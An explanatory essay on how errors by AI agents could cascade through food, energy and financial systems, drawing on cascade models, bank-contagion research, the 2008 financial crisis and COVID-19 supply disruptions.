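# AI agents in food, energy and financial systems: how failures could spread, and what COVID-19 and the 2008 crisis show

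## How small failures spread through essential systems

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly harms many people, such as electricity, food supply, payments and communications. Software has run parts of these systems for decades, but AI agents are newer. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or software over many steps, rather than only answering questions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "agent" more broadly, for any active software component with a function, even a program that regulates a heating system. The narrower sense is more useful here because an AI agent with the right passwords can do far more than a thermostat. The question is whether a mistake by such an agent, with too few people watching, could grow into a widespread loss of essential services.

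How far a small failure spreads depends largely on operational access and supervision. Operational access is the permission and technical means to change a live system. Supervision is people's ability to see what an agent does, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time.

An agent that works out how much milk a supermarket chain needs tomorrow has operational access if its order goes straight to the dairy, but not if a buyer reads the figure and places the order herself. If the orders go straight through and a buyer checks them at nine, after the trucks have left at six, she can see and understand a mistake but can no longer reverse it, so supervision fails only because it comes too late. An agent that charges and discharges a large battery for an electricity company also has operational access, and a supervisor may have only seconds to step in. In finance, trades made by an agent that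 sells shares for a pension fund are hard to reverse, so supervision has to come before the trade, for instance as a cap on order size. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "bounded deployment" for an arrangement that combines such limits: narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to roll changes back, and human approval for some actions.

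### Cascades and common-mode failures

Suppose card payments and supermarket deliveries in one town both stop on the same morning. If the payment failure came first and left delivery drivers unable to buy fuel, this would be a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. If the payment company and the delivery company rent computers from the same provider and that provider went down, it would be a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness, without one causing another.

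A cascade and a common-mode failure look identical from the street. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper mostly about far larger catastrophes, point out that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. To establish one, an investigator needs a mechanism, the right order of events, and some reason to think that the second service would have kept running if the first had not failed. The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. A fuel reserve at the delivery depot would have stopped the cascade but done nothing about the shared provider, while a second provider would have helped only with the common-mode failure. Real incidents can also combine the two, as when a shared fault disables three services and their loss brings down a fourth.

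### The arithmetic of a cascade

The simplest model of a cascade uses one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) applies this model, which comes from the study of epidemics and family trees, to blackouts, writing λ for R. One failure causes R failures on average, and those cause R² more, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. The whole chain consists of the first failure plus, on average, R chains just like it, so the expected total T satisfies T = 1 + R × T. If R is below 1, this gives T = 1/(1 − R).

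| R | Expected total failures | Chains that end within three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 58% |

The last column follows from the probability formula that Dobson and colleagues give for a chain with one initial failure, in which the number of follow-on failures varies at random around R. The formula partly explains why a system can look safe until shortly before it becomes unsafe. Someone who watches ordinary incidents would struggle to tell R = 0.9 from R = 0.99, since in both cases most disturbances stop after a failure or two. Yet the expected damage is ten times as large at R = 0.99, and nearly all of the difference comes from rare, long chains that may not have happened yet.

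The expected total also rises faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A company that slowly uses up its spare capacity therefore gets almost no warning from its own accident record until R is close to 1. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because the sum has no limit. A chain of failures may still end by chance, but it often grows until nothing is left to fail or something outside the model stops it.

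Systems may drift in that direction. Dobson and colleagues cite evidence that power grids settle near the critical level of loading, because the pressure to use expensive lines fully competes with the pressure for reliability.

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) analysed 8,864 automatic line outages recorded over ten years by one North American utility. The average R was 0.29, and most chains were short and cut off no customers. But R rose within a chain, from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38 at the second and 0.52 at the third, before levelling off at roughly 0.75. This rise makes long chains much more common than the average suggests. With a constant R of 0.29, the 6,254 outages that started chains should have led to about 0.03 outages at the tenth step over the whole decade, but the utility recorded 31. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a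 Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, also found that propagation increases as a cascade continues, presumably because each lost line leaves the remaining ones with more to carry.

Some of the measured R may well reflect common-mode failure rather than propagation, because Dobson and Carreras grouped outages by timing alone. Outages less than an hour apart belonged to the same chain, and gaps of more than a minute separated the steps within it. Under this rule, a storm that knocks down four lines over ten minutes would count as propagation, even though no line brought down another.

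The formula also treats all failures as alike and independent of each other. It ignores repairs and time, so a chain of failures that takes a week looks the same as one that takes a minute. It sets no upper limit on the number of failures, whereas a real grid has a finite number of lines. Dobson and colleagues also point to two things that stop real blackouts before they reach the whole network: operators or automatic devices disconnect some customers to relieve the rest of the grid, and parts of the grid split off and keep running as islands. R is best used to think about how close a system is to trouble, as it is a poor forecast of how much will break.

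### Buffers and tight coupling

The usual way to lower R is to keep a buffer, meaning spare stock, capacity, capital or time that absorbs a shock before it is passed on. A bakery with three days of flour can keep baking if its mill closes for two. A power company keeps generators in reserve, and a bank keeps capital so that its owners, rather than its depositors, bear the loss from a bad loan. Buffers cost money every day but are rarely needed, so they are easy to cut.

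Time is the buffer that people most easily overlook. It is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts technologies by two properties. Perrow called a system complex when its parts interact in ways that its operators did not plan and cannot readily see, and tightly coupled when one part affects the next too fast for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but usually leaves people time to step in. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected such systems to have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful the staff were, and he called these accidents "normal" for that reason, not because they were frequent.

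Sienicki and Sienicki rightly add that applying this argument to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in that deployment. An agent could tighten coupling by removing delays that served as buffers. If a clerk used to take an hour to pass on an order and an agent takes a second, the system loses nearly an hour of slack, even if nobody had counted it as a buffer. Engineers can deliberately restore some of that slack with circuit breakers, which are rules that pause activity automatically when it crosses a limit, and manual fallback, which is the ability to run a service by hand or by simpler means when its software fails.

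### Why dense connections help and then hurt

A buffer in one part of a system can also protect neighbouring parts if a connection lets them share it. Economists who study banks have worked out in some detail when this stops being true. They study systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system, rather than one firm or component, stops working.

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 banks. Each had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, split evenly among its borrowers, and had capital worth 4% of its assets. The researchers made one randomly chosen bank fail and assumed its lenders got nothing back. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets when one of them defaults, which is more than its capital, so it fails. A bank with eight borrowers loses only 2.5% and survives, but a second default raises its loss to 5% and it fails too.

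In the simulations, when banks had between three and four links on average, the chance that one failure would bring down more than 5% of the system peaked at about 80%. With more than eight links, this happened at most five times in 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time. The initial shock was the same in every run, but it landed in different parts of the network. Someone who had seen only the runs without widespread failure would have had no hint of the others. In the later version, *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) concluded that the system's record of withstanding fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to how well it would withstand future ones.

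In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) find that the turning point in their model is the banks' total spare cash. Suppose ten banks have large debts to one another, and each has 2 units of cash beyond what it owes to depositors and other creditors who must be paid first, for a total of 20. The model then gives the following numbers of failed banks, including the one that takes the original loss.

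| Pattern of lending | Loss of 15 at one bank | Loss of 25 at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, each bank owing only the next | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

For the smaller loss, full connection is clearly best, because nine lenders each take a loss they can afford. Once the loss exceeds 20 units, the banks together don't have enough spare cash to absorb it, and the same links spread the damage to all of them. Separating the banks into groups then saves five of them, but it concentrates the loss in the group that fails. That group's depositors and other first-in-line creditors bear 15 units of the loss, compared with 5 in the fully linked system.

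Failures can also spread without direct links between institutions. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued that losses on loans thin out as they spread over more lenders, whereas falling asset prices hit every holder at once and get worse with each failure. They also gave an example of how similarity does harm without any lending. Suppose five banks each hold a different asset, and each asset has a small, independent chance of collapse. If the banks instead all hold the same mixture of the five, each bank becomes far safer, because one bad asset is no longer enough to make it fail. But whenever one bank fails they all fail, and the chance of losing all five at once is about 26 times higher. Each bank's sensible effort to reduce its own risk creates this common-mode failure.

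These models may not be reliable enough to guide policy. In a reply reported in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on unvalidated toy models, and compared it to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The evidence from actual lending data is mixed. Gai and Kapadia cite studies that found relatively little scope for contagion among American and British banks, and somewhat more among German and Dutch ones. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that contagion risk first rises and then falls as networks become more connected, and that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks are especially prone to it.

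Applying the result to power or food needs extra care. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that it depends on debt, where a bank pays in full up to a point and then defaults. They note that in networks where effects pass along smoothly and in proportion, the ring is as stable as any other regular pattern. Like banks, power lines have a threshold, since they disconnect when overloaded. Many food suppliers probably have no threshold, or a less sharp one, because a dairy that is short of milk can send every shop a little less. Food also differs from finance because spare flour, unlike spare cash, cannot go wherever the loss is.

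### Where an agent could come in

There is still little direct evidence of failures cascading through AI systems. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their survey, only 23 concerned how failures spread from one system to another, while 157 concerned new abilities to attack or defend. The theory does provide a way to distinguish the things that could go wrong.

An agent could be the trigger, the event that starts a crisis, by sending one wrong order or opening one wrong switch. It would need operational access to do this. How far the damage spreads depends on the vulnerability, the weakness that lets a crisis grow, which will usually predate the agent. In the model, the agent causes the initial failure and R determines how far it spreads.

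Agents could also amplify a failure that starts elsewhere, say with a storm or a bad loan, by responding in ways that raise R. The concern is correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choices or mistakes at the same time, such as selling because prices fell or doubling their orders because a shelf was empty. Darius and colleagues describe trading agents herding in this way in an electricity market, but their scenario is hypothetical and not based on a real event.

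Finally, many services could share the same agent or underlying model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised model, data source or update channel can create a common-mode risk across organisations that are otherwise independent. An accidental error in an update would spread the same way. A grocer's ordering, a bank's fraud checks and a utility's maintenance planning might then go wrong on the same day with no failure passing between them. Even if R stays the same, there are more initial failures, and the expected total grows in proportion. For example, ten simultaneous failures at R = 0.9 lead to a total of 100 on average, as many as a single failure at R = 0.99.

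## The financial crisis of 2008

Between 2007 and 2009, losses on US subprime mortgages grew into the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Lenders gave these home loans to people with patchy credit records, no proof of income or no money for a down payment. Ben Bernanke chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), during the crisis. In testimony to the official US inquiry, Bernanke (2010) distinguished the triggers of the crisis from the vulnerabilities that spread and amplified the first shocks. He called subprime losses the most prominent trigger but argued that they were far too small to explain what followed.

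Borrowers owed more than $1 trillion on subprime mortgages, by his figure. In *Economic Challenges*, a speech from the same year, Bernanke (2010) said this was probably less than 1% of the world's financial assets. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) puts subprime lending between 2001 and 2006 at about $2.5 trillion, but many of the later loans probably replaced earlier ones. Mishkin (2011), who sat on the Fed's board until August 2008, recalled that by early that year estimates of the losses on securities built from the loans had reached about $500 billion. Bernanke pointed out that the world's stock markets quite often gain or lose more in a day than all the subprime losses up to 2010.

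### From risky mortgages to top-rated notes

Many subprime lenders sold their loans soon after making them. The banks that bought the loans pooled thousands of them and sold investors notes that paid out of the borrowers' monthly payments. They ranked the notes so that senior notes lost money only after the junior ones were worthless. Rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk, could then give their top grade, AAA, to senior notes backed by poor loans.

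Suppose a pool holds only two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior note loses money if either borrower defaults, and the senior note only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior note's risk is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the borrowers always default together because the same event ruins both, the senior note's risk is 10%, the same as for a single mortgage.

| The mortgages | Junior note loses | Senior note loses | Senior note made from two such senior notes loses |
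|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk each, independent | 19% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20% risk each, independent | 36% | 4% | 0.16% |
| 10% risk each, all default together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Pooling does not prevent any defaults. If each of the two mortgages in a pool has a 10% risk of default, the pool averages 0.2 defaults whether or not they coincide. When defaults coincide more often, losses shift from the junior note to the senior one, so the junior note becomes safer. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the borrowers' defaults raises the senior note's risk from 1% to 1.9%.

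The last column shows a second round of slicing, in which banks pooled existing notes and sold new ones called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. If the true risk of each mortgage is 20% rather than 10%, the senior note is four times as risky as it looked, and the second-round note is 16 times as risky. If all the mortgages default together, the second-round note is 1,000 times as risky as it looked. Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued that in real CDOs, too, slicing amplifies any error in judging the underlying loans. They concluded that most of these securities could have received high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

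They had little reason for such confidence, because the design of the loans made many borrowers likely to default at the same time. Gorton and Metrick explain that a typical subprime mortgage had a fixed interest rate for two or three years and then a much higher one, which essentially forced the borrower to take out a new loan. Borrowers could refinance while house prices rose, because they then owned a larger share of the house. Millions of households in different cities and jobs therefore depended on rising house prices. Prices began to fall in 2006, and defaults rose sharply from 2007.

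The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that CDOs were built using models in which good loans in one region would offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever subprime lending was common. The biggest losses were at banks that had put CDOs together, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and at companies that had guaranteed them, such as the insurer AIG. These firms had believed their own models and kept the slices they thought safest.

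### Leverage and forced sales

Losses of this kind need not cause a crisis if the owners of the assets can absorb them and wait. Many owners in 2007 could do neither, because they had little capital and had borrowed for very short periods.

Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital. According to figures in a Hoover Institution publication, Bear Stearns, one of the five large US investment banks, had $476 billion of assets and $12 billion of capital in January 2008, a leverage ratio of almost 40. A fall of just over 2.5% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

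High leverage also forces a firm to sell long before its capital is gone. Take a bank with assets of 100, debts of 96 and capital of 4, and so leverage of 25. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has assets of 99 and capital of 3, and its leverage rises to 33. To get back to 25 it can hold assets of only 75, so a loss of 1 means it must sell assets of 24 and use the money to repay debt.

If many banks do this at once, prices fall further. Suppose the remaining assets lose another 1%. The bank now has assets of 74.25 and capital of 2.25, which supports assets of 56.25, so it must sell another 18. Each bank is sensibly reducing its own risk, but its sales lower the value of what every other bank holds.

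For every dollar it loses, a bank that keeps its leverage constant must sell assets worth its leverage minus one, in dollars. Whether the selling dies out depends on how far it moves prices. If prices fall by 0.04% whenever the banks sell 1% of their assets, each 1% fall leads to a further fall of 0.96% at a leverage of 25, but only 0.36% at a leverage of 10. These ratios play the same role as R in the simple cascade model, and 0.96 is close to 1, the level at which the selling would no longer die out. In practice, the loop would weaken somewhat as the banks shrank, or if buyers with spare cash stepped in.

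A bank's lenders can start the same process even when the bank has lost nothing. Investment banks raised much of their money through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. This is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. The lender usually lends less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 4%, a bank with $4 of capital can hold $100 of securities financed this way. If lenders raise the haircut to 8%, it can hold only $50, so it has to sell half of its securities or find new money quickly.

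### The run on short-term lending

Regulated banks had long been protected against runs because the government insured small deposits and the Fed lent to banks that needed cash. By 2007 a large "shadow banking" system did much the same business without either protection. It included investment banks, money market funds and special vehicles that held mortgage securities. These vehicles funded themselves by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper, which they had to replace every few weeks or months.

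One such vehicle, Rhineland, belonged to IKB, a medium-sized German bank. In July 2007 investors stopped buying its paper, and IKB needed a rescue. None of the securities Rhineland held was in default, and only some were related to subprime loans, but investors worried that rating agencies might downgrade them. In August the amount of such paper outstanding in the US fell by almost $200 billion, and Bernanke noted that lenders withdrew even from vehicles that probably had no subprime exposure.

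The lenders' behaviour made sense. Someone who lends money for a few days at low interest earns very little for studying a pool of mortgages, and can ask for the money back instead. Even a lender who knows that a borrower is sound may want to withdraw the money before other lenders do, since few firms can survive having to sell everything in a hurry.

Gorton and Metrick argue that the run on repo was at the centre of the crisis. Their index of haircuts rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral. In their example, if the average haircut in a $10 trillion repo market rose from zero to 20%, banks would have to find $2 trillion elsewhere. But the index gives equal weight to nine classes of securities and leaves out US government debt, so a reading of 50% does not mean that half of all repo lending disappeared.

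*Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) measured the amounts actually lent and found a much smaller run. Repo lending against private asset-backed securities fell almost to zero, a drop of only $182 billion. An early presentation of the work put the fall in asset-backed commercial paper at $662 billion. The loss of repo was small for the system as a whole but severe for a few dealers.

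In reply, Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018), in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, pointed out that these data covered repos made through a clearing bank. A 2004 industry survey had found that the market for repos made directly between two firms was about three times as large, but nobody had collected full data on it. They therefore looked for signs of a run in the Fed's emergency lending. When haircuts on a type of security rose, banks brought more of that security to the Fed as collateral. This is good evidence that lenders also withdrew from direct repos, though it does not establish how much they withdrew. Short-term lenders almost certainly ran, but whether repo or commercial paper did more of the damage remains unclear because regulators did not collect full data at the time.

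### September 2008

Bear Stearns lost its short-term funding in March 2008. The Fed arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase and took on $30 billion of Bear's bad assets. Markets then calmed down. On September 8, the Congressional Budget Office still forecast that unemployment would rise to just 6.2% in 2009. The dates below come from Mishkin and from a lecture by Bernanke (2012).

| Date in 2008 | Event |
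|---|---|
| September 7 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee much of the US mortgage market |
| September 15 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announces that it will buy Merrill Lynch |
| September 16 | The Fed lends to AIG, and investors run from the Reserve Primary Fund |
| September 25 | Regulators close the bank Washington Mutual |
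| September 29 | Congress votes down a $700 billion rescue plan |
| October 3 | Congress passes the plan, and Wells Fargo announces that it will buy the bank Wachovia |

Lehman had more than $600 billion of assets, and its bankruptcy was the largest in US history. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. Such funds promise that investors can take out a dollar for every dollar they put in, and the fund could no longer keep that promise. Investors pulled out 90% of its assets. They also left other funds, and the assets of money market funds for institutions fell from $1.36 trillion in September to $0.97 trillion in October. This put pressure on banks, which had relied on these funds to buy their short-term debt.

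AIG had already made two large bets on housing. It had sold more than $400 billion of credit default swaps, which work like insurance on debt, to cover mortgage securities. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) describes the second bet. AIG's life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and brokers, who left cash with AIG as security, usually for a month. AIG was supposed to keep that cash ready to return, but by the end of 2007 it had put 65% of it into securities that depended, directly or indirectly, on house prices and mortgage defaults.

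After AIG reported large losses and rating agencies downgraded it, the banks and brokers began asking for their cash back, even before Lehman failed. On September 15 alone AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. The Fed lent it $85 billion the next day, and the state aid available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion. In December a company created by the New York Fed paid $20.5 billion for mortgage securities with a face value of $39.3 billion. AIG lost at least $21 billion on the bond lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps, and its total loss for 2008 was $99.3 billion.

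These two days contained both a cascade and a common-mode failure. The path from Lehman to the Reserve Primary Fund, then to other funds and the banks, fits the definition of a cascade because the mechanism is clear and the events happened in the right order. The common-mode failure arose because AIG and Lehman had both bet on American housing. AIG would have been in serious trouble even if Lehman had survived, though Lehman's failure made AIG's lenders leave faster. Mishkin doubts that saving Lehman would have prevented the crisis, because the system was already so weak that some other failure could have set it off. His view is compatible with Bernanke's statement to the inquiry that Lehman's failure "worsened the crisis enormously".

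A common measure of financial stress is how much more interest banks charge each other than the US government pays to borrow. The gap was about 0.4 percentage points before August 2007, passed 3 points two days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and passed 4.5 points on October 10. By then banks were hoarding cash. The panic eased after the government put capital into the banks and guaranteed some of their debts, while the Fed lent heavily, including to firms it does not normally lend to.

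The crisis severely damaged the wider economy. Based on Mishkin's figures, US output fell by about 3.3% over the last two quarters of 2008 and the first of 2009. World output fell by about 3.5% in six months. US unemployment passed 10% by October 2009, compared with the 6.2% forecast thirteen months earlier. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted about four million families who had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time it reported.

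### Why each firm looked safe

Few people at these firms thought they were gambling. The head of Citigroup told the Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage notes would not have seemed remarkable to him. Banks that held AAA notes, along with their competitors, lenders and regulators, relied on the same few respected agencies to judge the notes safe, and on models with the same flaw. The Commission remarked that too many firms had been "thinking alike".

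When investors lost confidence in the ratings, they had no equivalent of an automated system's manual fallback. Bernanke noted that even those who wanted to do their own analysis often could not get the information they needed. Since they could not tell good notes from bad ones, they refused both, and firms that had all bought on the same signal now had to sell on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), warns that many firms using a single AI model would create the same kind of shared exposure, which no firm can diversify away.

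Ordinary measures of safety also did not reveal the problem. At large US bank holding companies, capital rose a little relative to assets between 2001 and 2006, but more of it was in items that could not absorb losses, such as intangible assets. Other firms kept their borrowing in vehicles off their balance sheets. Regulators checked one institution at a time, and no US agency had enough authority to limit risks to the system as a whole.

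Bernanke gave an example of what this approach could not catch. Most of the vehicles that issued asset-backed commercial paper were small compared with the banks behind them. If the Fed had tried to close one, the bank could have correctly objected that the vehicle was too small to threaten it. But many banks had such vehicles, which all depended on the same nervous lenders. Haldane and May's example of five banks that all hold the same mix of assets is a simplified version of this.

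Supervisors also had too little information. A month before Lehman collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who would lose money on Lehman's derivatives. But the Commission concluded that regulators had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them. It blamed the crisis on human decisions rather than "computer models gone haywire".

### Was the first shock really small?

Bernanke's account explains how a loss of a few hundred billion dollars could lead to a world recession. He also described another, less famous trigger. In June 2007 investors suddenly stopped funding loans to risky companies, and the modest fall in the price of existing loans further damaged confidence in short-term markets. If several unrelated problems could set off the same crisis, its size must have depended mainly on the financial system's vulnerabilities.

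Critics reply that he chose the wrong trigger. By 2012 the fall in house prices had wiped out nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, many times the subprime losses. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argue that this did most harm through household debt. A family that has borrowed 90% of the price of its house loses all the savings it put into the house if prices fall by 10%, and is likely to cut its spending sharply. Households had a lot of debt by then. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the Commission's finding that growth in consumer spending accounted for at least 67% of US economic growth in every year from 1998 to 2005. An economy that depends this much on consumers would suffer if they stopped borrowing, even without a panic.

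In a later speech, *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) answered that the collapse of internet stocks a few years earlier had destroyed even more wealth, over $8 trillion, but led to only a mild recession. He thought the difference was that many kinds of investors shared the stock losses, while mortgage losses were concentrated in highly leveraged financial firms. He added that much of the fall in house prices came after September 2008 and was better seen as a result of the crisis.

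The comparison with internet stocks weakens Mian and Sufi's argument less than it seems to, because their argument also predicts a milder recession when shares fall. Shareholders tend to be richer and less indebted than subprime borrowers. In both accounts, a loss does more harm when it falls on highly leveraged people or firms. The accounts differ mainly over whether households or banks mattered more.

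Gorton emphasizes the panic in explaining the crisis. He and Metrick followed the prices of 392 securities and related assets, and found that bonds with no link to subprime housing lost value, and that these losses tracked signs of stress among banks rather than the price of subprime mortgages. They called this a correlation. It is consistent with lenders fleeing anything they could not easily judge, but it does not show that the assets were sound. AIG's managers had insisted that their mortgage securities would eventually pay in full, but McDonald and Paulson checked these securities up to October 2014 and found that a number had suffered permanent losses.

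The timing of the recession helps to separate the effects of the housing collapse from those of the financial panic. The recession officially began in December 2007, nine months before Lehman failed, which suggests that household debt and falling house prices were already doing harm. But output kept growing into the second quarter of 2008, and the steep fall came only after the panic in September. Most plausibly, housing alone would have caused a recession, and the run on leveraged firms made it a disaster. Hennessey (2011) likewise argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* that single-cause explanations were too simple, although he also thought that the Commission's majority had blamed too many things.

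The 2008 crisis is a limited guide to what a mistake by a single AI agent could do. It is strong evidence that shared beliefs, thin capital and short-term debt can multiply a loss many times, but much weaker evidence that a trivial error can bring down a healthy system, because the trigger was hundreds of billions of dollars of bad loans made over years.

### What governments changed

The reforms mostly rebuilt financial buffers and helped supervisors see risks. International regulators required banks to hold more and better-quality capital, and enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a period when lenders withdraw funding. In 2009 the Fed began running stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and comparing groups of firms to look for shared risks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a council to monitor the whole financial system and a procedure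 for closing large failing firms that are not banks. It also moved many derivatives to central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract and covers the loss if one of them defaults. This makes it less likely that the failure of a firm like AIG will bring down its trading partners, but it makes them all depend on the clearing house, so the law also tightened supervision of clearing houses. The market stress of March 2020 later seriously tested the new arrangements.

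## COVID-19 and the supply of food, energy and money

In the spring of 2020, governments responded to COVID-19 by closing schools, restaurants and workplaces across much of the world within a few weeks. A shock that large is poor evidence of what one small mistake could do. But at a few points during those months, a fairly small further change had a large effect, and these cases matter most for judging how far an AI agent's error might spread.

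### Food

People ate about as much as before, but more of it at home. Americans had been spending roughly half of their food budget on meals away from home, and much of that food came in forms that shops could not sell. Mills packed flour in large sacks for bakeries, and dairies filled small cartons for schools. Packing lines could not switch quickly, so some farmers poured away milk while supermarkets limited how much each customer could buy.

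Panic buying made the mismatch worse, and a small amount of it was enough to empty a shelf. A household that eats one bag of pasta a week and keeps one spare might decide to keep three spare, so it buys three bags that week instead of one. If one household in ten does this, the shop's pasta sales rise by 20% for a week, although nobody is eating more. Once the first shelves are empty, the other nine households have a sensible reason to do the same, and if they all do, sales triple.

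Meat production failed more seriously. A few dozen very large plants slaughter most US cattle and pigs, and their workers stand close together indoors, where the virus spread easily. In April 2020 a plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, that produced 4 to 5% of US pork closed. At the lowest point, around the start of May, US plants were slaughtering roughly 40% fewer cattle and pigs than a year earlier. This was mostly a common-mode failure, but it cascaded to farms, where pigs kept growing in full barns and some farmers killed animals they could not sell. Wholesale beef prices about doubled between early April and mid-May. The plants reopened with screens between workers, and by mid-June slaughter was close to normal. Over the full year, the US produced slightly more red meat than in 2019.

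Export bans could have done wider harm. When one country stops selling grain abroad, the world price rises, which gives other countries a reason to stop too, as happened with rice in 2007 and 2008. In March and April 2020, Vietnam suspended new rice exports, Russia capped its grain exports and Kazakhstan restricted exports of wheat flour. This time the world had large grain stocks and good harvests, and the restrictions stopped spreading. Governments lifted many of them within weeks.

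Food supply largely held up in rich countries, though particular products ran short. The worst harm came from lost income. The United Nations estimated that around 100 million more people went hungry in 2020 than in 2019, largely because they could no longer afford food. World cereal prices rose by about 27% in 2021, after the first emergency had passed.

### The bullwhip effect

Firms stock up much as households do, and along a chain of firms a small rise in sales can become a very large rise in production. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

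In a simple example, a shop buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Each firm tries to hold two weeks' stock, based on its latest weekly sales. Customers have been buying 100 units a week, so each firm starts with 200. One week, customers buy 110. The shop has 90 left and now wants 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler ships those 130, has 70 left and wants 260, so it orders 190. The factory ships those 190, has 10 left and wants 380, so it makes 370.

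Each firm orders enough to replace what it sold, plus two weeks' worth of the increase, so the increase triples at every stage, from 10 to 30, 90 and 270. If customers keep buying 110 a week, the following happens.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
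| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A lasting 10% rise in sales causes the factory to nearly quadruple its output and then shut down for a week. Nobody in the chain has made an arithmetic mistake or acted unreasonably on the information they had.

The example depends on some strong assumptions. Each firm sees only the orders it receives, treats one week's orders as the new normal, and corrects its stock in a single step. Deliveries arrive before the next week starts, and the factory can make 370 units at once, which few real factories could do. A factory that could make only 120 a week would still fill every order in this example from its stock, so the spike would disappear. But that stock would take weeks to recover, and a further rise in sales before then could leave the wholesaler short.

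Changing any of the first three assumptions calms the chain considerably. These are the orders in the first week under four different rules:

| Ordering rule | Shop | Wholesaler | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore two weeks' stock at once | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| Close only a quarter of the gap each week | 115 | 123 | 134 |
| Every firm sets its stock target from the shop's sales | 130 | 150 | 170 |
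| Every firm keeps a fixed stock of 200 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Stock protects against a failed delivery, but here it also amplifies the increase. With four weeks' stock instead of two, each stage would multiply the increase by five. This happens because the size of the buffer depends on the latest sales figure. The last rule avoids this but gives slightly less protection. A clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent could follow any of the four rules.

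The effect also works in reverse. Carmakers cut their orders for computer chips in the spring of 2020 because they expected weak sales. Demand recovered sooner than they had planned, but chipmakers had already promised much of their capacity to electronics companies. Car factories stood idle in 2021 for lack of chips.

### How lockdown losses spread between industries

A factory that cannot get a part may have to stop, and its customers may then have to stop too. How far stoppages spread depends heavily on which parts each factory can do without. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) studied this in *In and out of lockdown* with a model of 55 British industries. Every simulated day, each industry places orders, produces what its workers and stocks allow, and divides any shortfall among its customers in proportion to their orders. Industries restock gradually, closing about a tenth of the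 gap between their stocks and their targets each day, and the targets stay at pre-pandemic levels.

The standard way to model a shortage is to assume that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of any input halves its output. The steel industry buys restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients, so this assumption implies that closing restaurants stops steelmaking. To avoid this, the researchers asked industry analysts to judge whether each industry could operate for two months without each of its inputs. Steelmakers need iron and energy, but they can operate for a while without restaurants and management consultants.

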